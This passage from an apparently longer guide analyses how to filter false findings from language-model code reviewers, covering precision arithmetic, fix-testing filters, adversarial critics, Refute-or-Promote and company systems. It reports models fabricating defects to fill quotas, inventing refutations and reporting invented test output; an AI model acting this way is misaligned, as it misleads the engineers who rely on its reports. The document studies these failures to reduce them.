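In the earlier example of 100 code changes, a reviewer with a quota of three returned 44 real findings and 256 false or trivial ones. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the others. It passes on about 40 real findings and 26 false or trivial ones, which raises precision from 15% to 61%. If each false or trivial finding takes three minutes to dismiss, the team would spend about an hour and a quarter dismissing them instead of nearly 13 hours.

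Suppose the reviewer has no quota but reports every suspicion, and so produces 20 false findings rather than the 10 assumed earlier. The same filter keeps about 40 of the 44 real findings and 2 of the 20 false ones, for a precision of 95%. The filter therefore reduces the harm of a quota but doesn't eliminate it. With the quota, it also has to check 300 candidates instead of 64.

If a filter keeps a share r of the real findings and a share f of the false ones, then

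real ÷ false after the filter = (r / f) × (real ÷ false before it)

Here r/f is 9. To reach 95% precision on the padded list, the filter would have to keep 90% of the real findings and fewer than 1% of the false ones.

A filter cannot recover defects the reviewer missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), which pairs a security scanner with a language model that sorts its alerts, notes that the pair's recall can't exceed the scanner's. In the example, recall falls from 80% to 72% because the filter drops about four real findings.

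Designers might therefore consider combining a quota with a filter. Suppose the quota made the reviewer find five more of the 55 defects, so that it returned 49 real findings and 251 false ones. After filtering, about 44 real findings and 25 false ones would remain, compared with 40 and 2 without the quota. The team would have to dismiss roughly five extra false findings for each extra defect, which is worthwhile if missing a defect does far more harm than dismissing a false finding. But the reviewer might have found the same five defects, without inventing others to fill a quota, if it had been told to report every suspicion.

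The arithmetic also assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Suppose a quarter of the 256 false findings come from misunderstandings that the filter shares, and the filter keeps 90% of those. It would then pass on about 77 false findings instead of 26, and precision would fall to 34%. Models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited in Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

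Even without shared mistakes, a lenient filter improves the list very little. The typical judge that Jain and colleagues tested accepted about 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback. At those rates, filtering would raise the padded list's precision only from 15% to 18%.

### Testing the reviewer's own fix

Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the reviewer's proposed fix as evidence, and added it to their fullest prompt, which asks for a fix. When the reviewer rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification.

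| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Approves the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Approves the original, since the fix would have broken it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's own tests and has the reviewer judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keeps the rejection |

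A proposed fix might make the mean function return zero for an empty list. The original and the fix give the same output for every non-empty list, so the filter would approve the original and discard the finding. But if GPT-4o overlooked the word "non-empty" and wrote a test that expected zero for an empty list, the original would fail and the fix would pass. The filter would then keep a fabricated finding.

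The table shows the percentages before and after filtering on the two larger benchmarks.

| Model | Correct code rejected, HumanEval | Correct code rejected, MBPP | Buggy code accepted, HumanEval | Buggy code accepted, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 → 23.2 | 88.7 → 40.0 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 0.0 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 → 5.8 | 30.1 → 10.2 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 11.1 → 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0 → 8.7 | 61.2 → 27.2 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
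| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 → 27.4 | 90.8 → 23.6 | 4.9 → 6.1 | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 → 16.5 | 74.1 → 43.5 | 3.7 → 5.5 | 4.3 → 4.7 |

False rejections fell for every model, by an average of about 38 percentage points on HumanEval and 40 on MBPP. The small changes in the last two columns are less reliable. The filter can only turn a rejection into an approval, so it can't be why Gemini accepted buggy code less often afterwards. The before and after figures probably come from separate runs that differed by chance.

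With GPT-4o, the filter would prevent about 78 false rejections on HumanEval's 164 tasks but add three missed bugs. If a missed bug is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the ratio used earlier, the filter does more harm than good here, but it would be worthwhile if only one program in 20 were buggy.

The filter had an advantage in this experiment that few real reviews have, because the benchmark's tests already separate most correct programs from buggy ones. A team with tests that good could run them without asking a reviewer. A reviewer is most useful for finding defects that the tests miss, but this filter is likely to discard those findings. Jin and Chen saw signs of this on the smallest benchmark, QuixBugs, which often has few tests. For four of the five models, the share of buggy programs accepted rose by 2.5 percentage points after filtering.

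### A critic that must cite code

In Adversarial Review, the protocol that Qiu and Gill tested, one agent examines the work and writes a review. A second agent, the critic, has the same information and judges whether each finding is a real bug and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer then responds, and the exchange continues until they agree or reach five rounds, with no edits to the work during that time.

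Qiu and Gill scored the resulting reviews on 100 real pull requests by their F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high. In the example of 100 changes with a quota, the filter lowers recall from 80% to 72% but raises precision so much that F1 rises from 0.25 to 0.66.

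| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Reviewer and critic, first version | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, with cited evidence | 0.533 |

The first version did worse than a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug, and the judging model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected, pointing out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic withdrew the objection, and the final review omitted the bug.

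Qiu and Gill then changed only the prompts. A critic that disagreed with a finding now had to either cite code that contradicted it or say that it had a doubt but no contradicting code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the finding. If the critic only had a doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the bug.

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Qiu and Gill revised the prompts after studying failures on the benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 pull requests, which favours the revised version. The judging model counted a comment as right when it matched one from the human reviewer, so a comment reporting a real bug that the human missed could count as an error. F1 alone also doesn't show whether the change removed false findings or recovered real ones.

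The revised critic is still only partly a filter, because it is also prompted to name missed bugs. The reviewer must include any bug the critic names, even if the critic cites no evidence. To check every finding, a designer would need to put the critic's additions through the same test as the reviewer's findings.

Another of Qiu and Gill's experiments suggests that checking a review can be more useful than adding to it. On 105 programming problems, an agent that revised its code using the combined findings of two reviewers solved 75%, slightly fewer than the 77% it solved without any review. With one reviewer and a critic that checked the review, it solved 87%. Both set-ups used three agents, but the one with the critic allowed more rounds of discussion and editing, which may explain some of the improvement.

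### Agents told to disprove each finding

Agarwal went further and told agents to "kill" findings. The process, called Refute-or-Promote, looks for defects in security software and other widely used code. Several agents first search different parts of the code, and each has to explain why its own candidate might not be exploitable. The candidates then go through four stages:

- **Stage A:** One agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability, and two others try to disprove it. Those two see only the claim, so the supporting argument can't influence them. The candidate survives if neither refutes it from the code and the first agent describes a plausible attack.
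- **Stage B:** Two agents argue for the candidate and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
- **Stage C:** Agents try to reproduce the flaw by running the software, then recheck its severity.
- **Stage D:** A model from a different family receives a short summary and criticises the finding independently.

Over 31 days, the process rejected about 135 of some 171 candidates, or 79%. The work led to four entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, one still under embargo, and to several other fixes that maintainers accepted. Some of the remaining candidates were therefore real, but the 79% does not measure accuracy, since a process that rejected everything would score 100%. Agarwal also developed the stages during the project and assigned many rejections to them afterwards. In the two campaigns that used the settled version, the process rejected 25 of 30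 candidates.

The stage that runs the software exists because of an earlier failure. More than 80 agents, including ten assigned to review the claim, wrongly agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a padding oracle. A padding oracle is a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and observing which ones the software treats as correctly formatted.

The agents had assumed that correct formatting meant the software had recovered the real key. That is true for the original message, but an altered copy with correct formatting produces a wrong key. The wrong key fails a later check in the same way as a badly formatted message, so the attacker learns nothing. A separate agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which disproved what all the reviewers had accepted.

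If ten reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of spotting the mistake, all ten would miss it only about once in 1,000 cases. But the actual reviewers shared a false assumption, so their agreement was weak evidence. Models from another family can help. In Agarwal's review of the file-system library libfuse, one such model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from the original family had approved.

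### What argument, citation and execution can settle

A filter can check a finding by reasoning about it, by asking for a passage that supports or contradicts it, or by running the program. Each method tests something different, and the methods can disagree about the same finding.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open | Effect on the empty-list finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether the reasoning contradicts itself or skips a step | How the program behaves | Depends on what the checker assumes |
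| Citation | Whether the code or specification contains certain words | Whether something elsewhere changes what they mean | Drops it, because the specification says "non-empty" |
| Execution | What the program does with a particular input | Whether it should do something else | Keeps it, because the crash is real |

When a finding survives an argument, it has been tested only against the objections that were raised. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) uses one model to attack another's proofs in economic theory. It treats a proof's survival as evidence that the proof is correct, but not as a guarantee, because neither model would notice a mistake that they share.

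A program can easily check a citation by searching the file for the quoted words, but an accurate quotation can still support a false finding. While reviewing the C++ language standard, several of Agarwal's agents confirmed a "defect" that was a deliberate decision. The explanation appeared only in the changelog of a proposal, so checking quotations against the standard would not have exposed the mistake.

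Running the code gives the strongest evidence of how it behaves, provided the reviewer doesn't supply the results itself. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a test to demonstrate a bug and another checks the test. The checker decides what the program should do if the bug is real, copies the test into a fresh workspace, runs it again and trusts its own results over the reported ones. This guards against invented output and files left over from earlier attempts.

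The test can still be wrong. One of Agarwal's demonstrations seemed to show that the encryption library wolfSSL was leaking data, but it had only detected its own calculation. A test may also use settings that no real user would choose.

For code, a filter should therefore check that the specification permits the input before running the program on it. A plan or an essay usually can't be run, so the filter has to rely on citations, and a person has to decide more of the cases.

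### Filters in company code review

Filters that companies have built are much weaker than the one in the arithmetic example. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer at ByteDance in which one model looks for breaches of 219 rules and another decides whether to keep each comment. On 1,397 test cases, the filter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% and lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. If each correct comment describes a different defect, these figures imply that the filter kept about 87% of the correct comments and 61% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, it would raise the precision of the padded list from 15% to only 20%. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system for the video company Kuaishou. The system scores each comment on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how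 serious the problem is. A validator then rereads the code and scores the remaining comments again. With Llama 3.1 405B, the validator reduced the false-alarm rate from 87.8% to 75.4%, but it also reduced the share of known serious bugs that the system caught from 31.1% to 20.0%.

The percentages fit a test set of 45 faulty changes, so the validator lost about five of the 14 serious bugs that the system had found. The loss varied widely between models. With Mistral Large, the validator lowered the false-alarm rate from 91.1% to 87.1% without losing any serious bugs. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the share of serious bugs caught from 20.0% to 2.2%. All these models are now old, so a designer would need to repeat the test with a current one.

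### Real defects that a filter discards

An agent told to disprove a finding may invent a refutation, just as a reviewer told to find problems may invent a defect. The risk of losing a real defect grows when any one of several agents can reject a finding. Suppose a finding must survive five agents, the number in Agarwal's first two stages, and each agent wrongly refutes a real defect 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a real defect has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of surviving.

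Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a real vulnerability in lcms2, a colour-management library. They reasoned that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver it. A person then had another agent look for smaller files, and it found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the flaw. Agarwal proposes having an agent try to rescue findings that were unanimously rejected, but has not tested this.

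Filters in other settings also tend to reject too much. *ARBITRA* (2026), which identifies attack techniques in reports about security threats, compared a structured debate with a single checking model. The single model's main fault was discarding correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones, and it discarded more when the researchers tampered with the reports.

This loss doesn't always happen. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a checker from a different model family reduced the number of harmless code samples wrongly flagged from 119 to 78 out of 130, without dropping any of the vulnerable ones. However, 60% of the harmless samples were still flagged.

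A designer can choose how cautious the filter should be. When ByteDance trained its filter to give a verdict before its reasons, 77% of the comments it kept were correct, but it kept only 69% of the correct ones. When the filter reasoned first, 66% of the comments it kept were correct, and it kept 82% of the correct ones. ByteDance chose the verdict-first version, which was also much faster.

Requiring a demonstration of each bug can discard real bugs that are hard to trigger. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests for each suspected bug and doesn't report it if a set number of attempts all fail to trigger it. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of triggering a real bug, three attempts would miss about a third of these bugs, and ten would miss about 3%.

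To reveal these losses, a team has to report what happened to the defects at each stage. For the example with a quota, the full account would be:

| | Real defects | False or trivial findings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the reviewer | 11 | – |
| Dropped by the filter | 4 | 230 |
| Passed on | 40 | 26 |
| Total | 55 | 256 |

Measuring only the last stage would give a precision of 61% and would not reveal the four discarded defects. A team can fill in the column of real defects by planting known ones and measuring recall before and after the filter. The team should also run clean controls through both stages and count the false findings that remain.

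In ordinary use, where nobody knows how many defects exist, people can check a random sample of the rejected findings without seeing the filter's reasons. A small sample leaves considerable doubt. If Agarwal had rechecked 30 of the 135 rejected candidates and found no real defects, close to 10% of all the rejected candidates, or about 13, could still have been real vulnerabilities.

The filter's log should also distinguish "refuted" findings from "unconfirmed" ones. The empty-list finding is refuted, but a suspected crash that three tests failed to trigger is only unconfirmed. If that crash could expose customer data, a person should see the finding before the program drops it.
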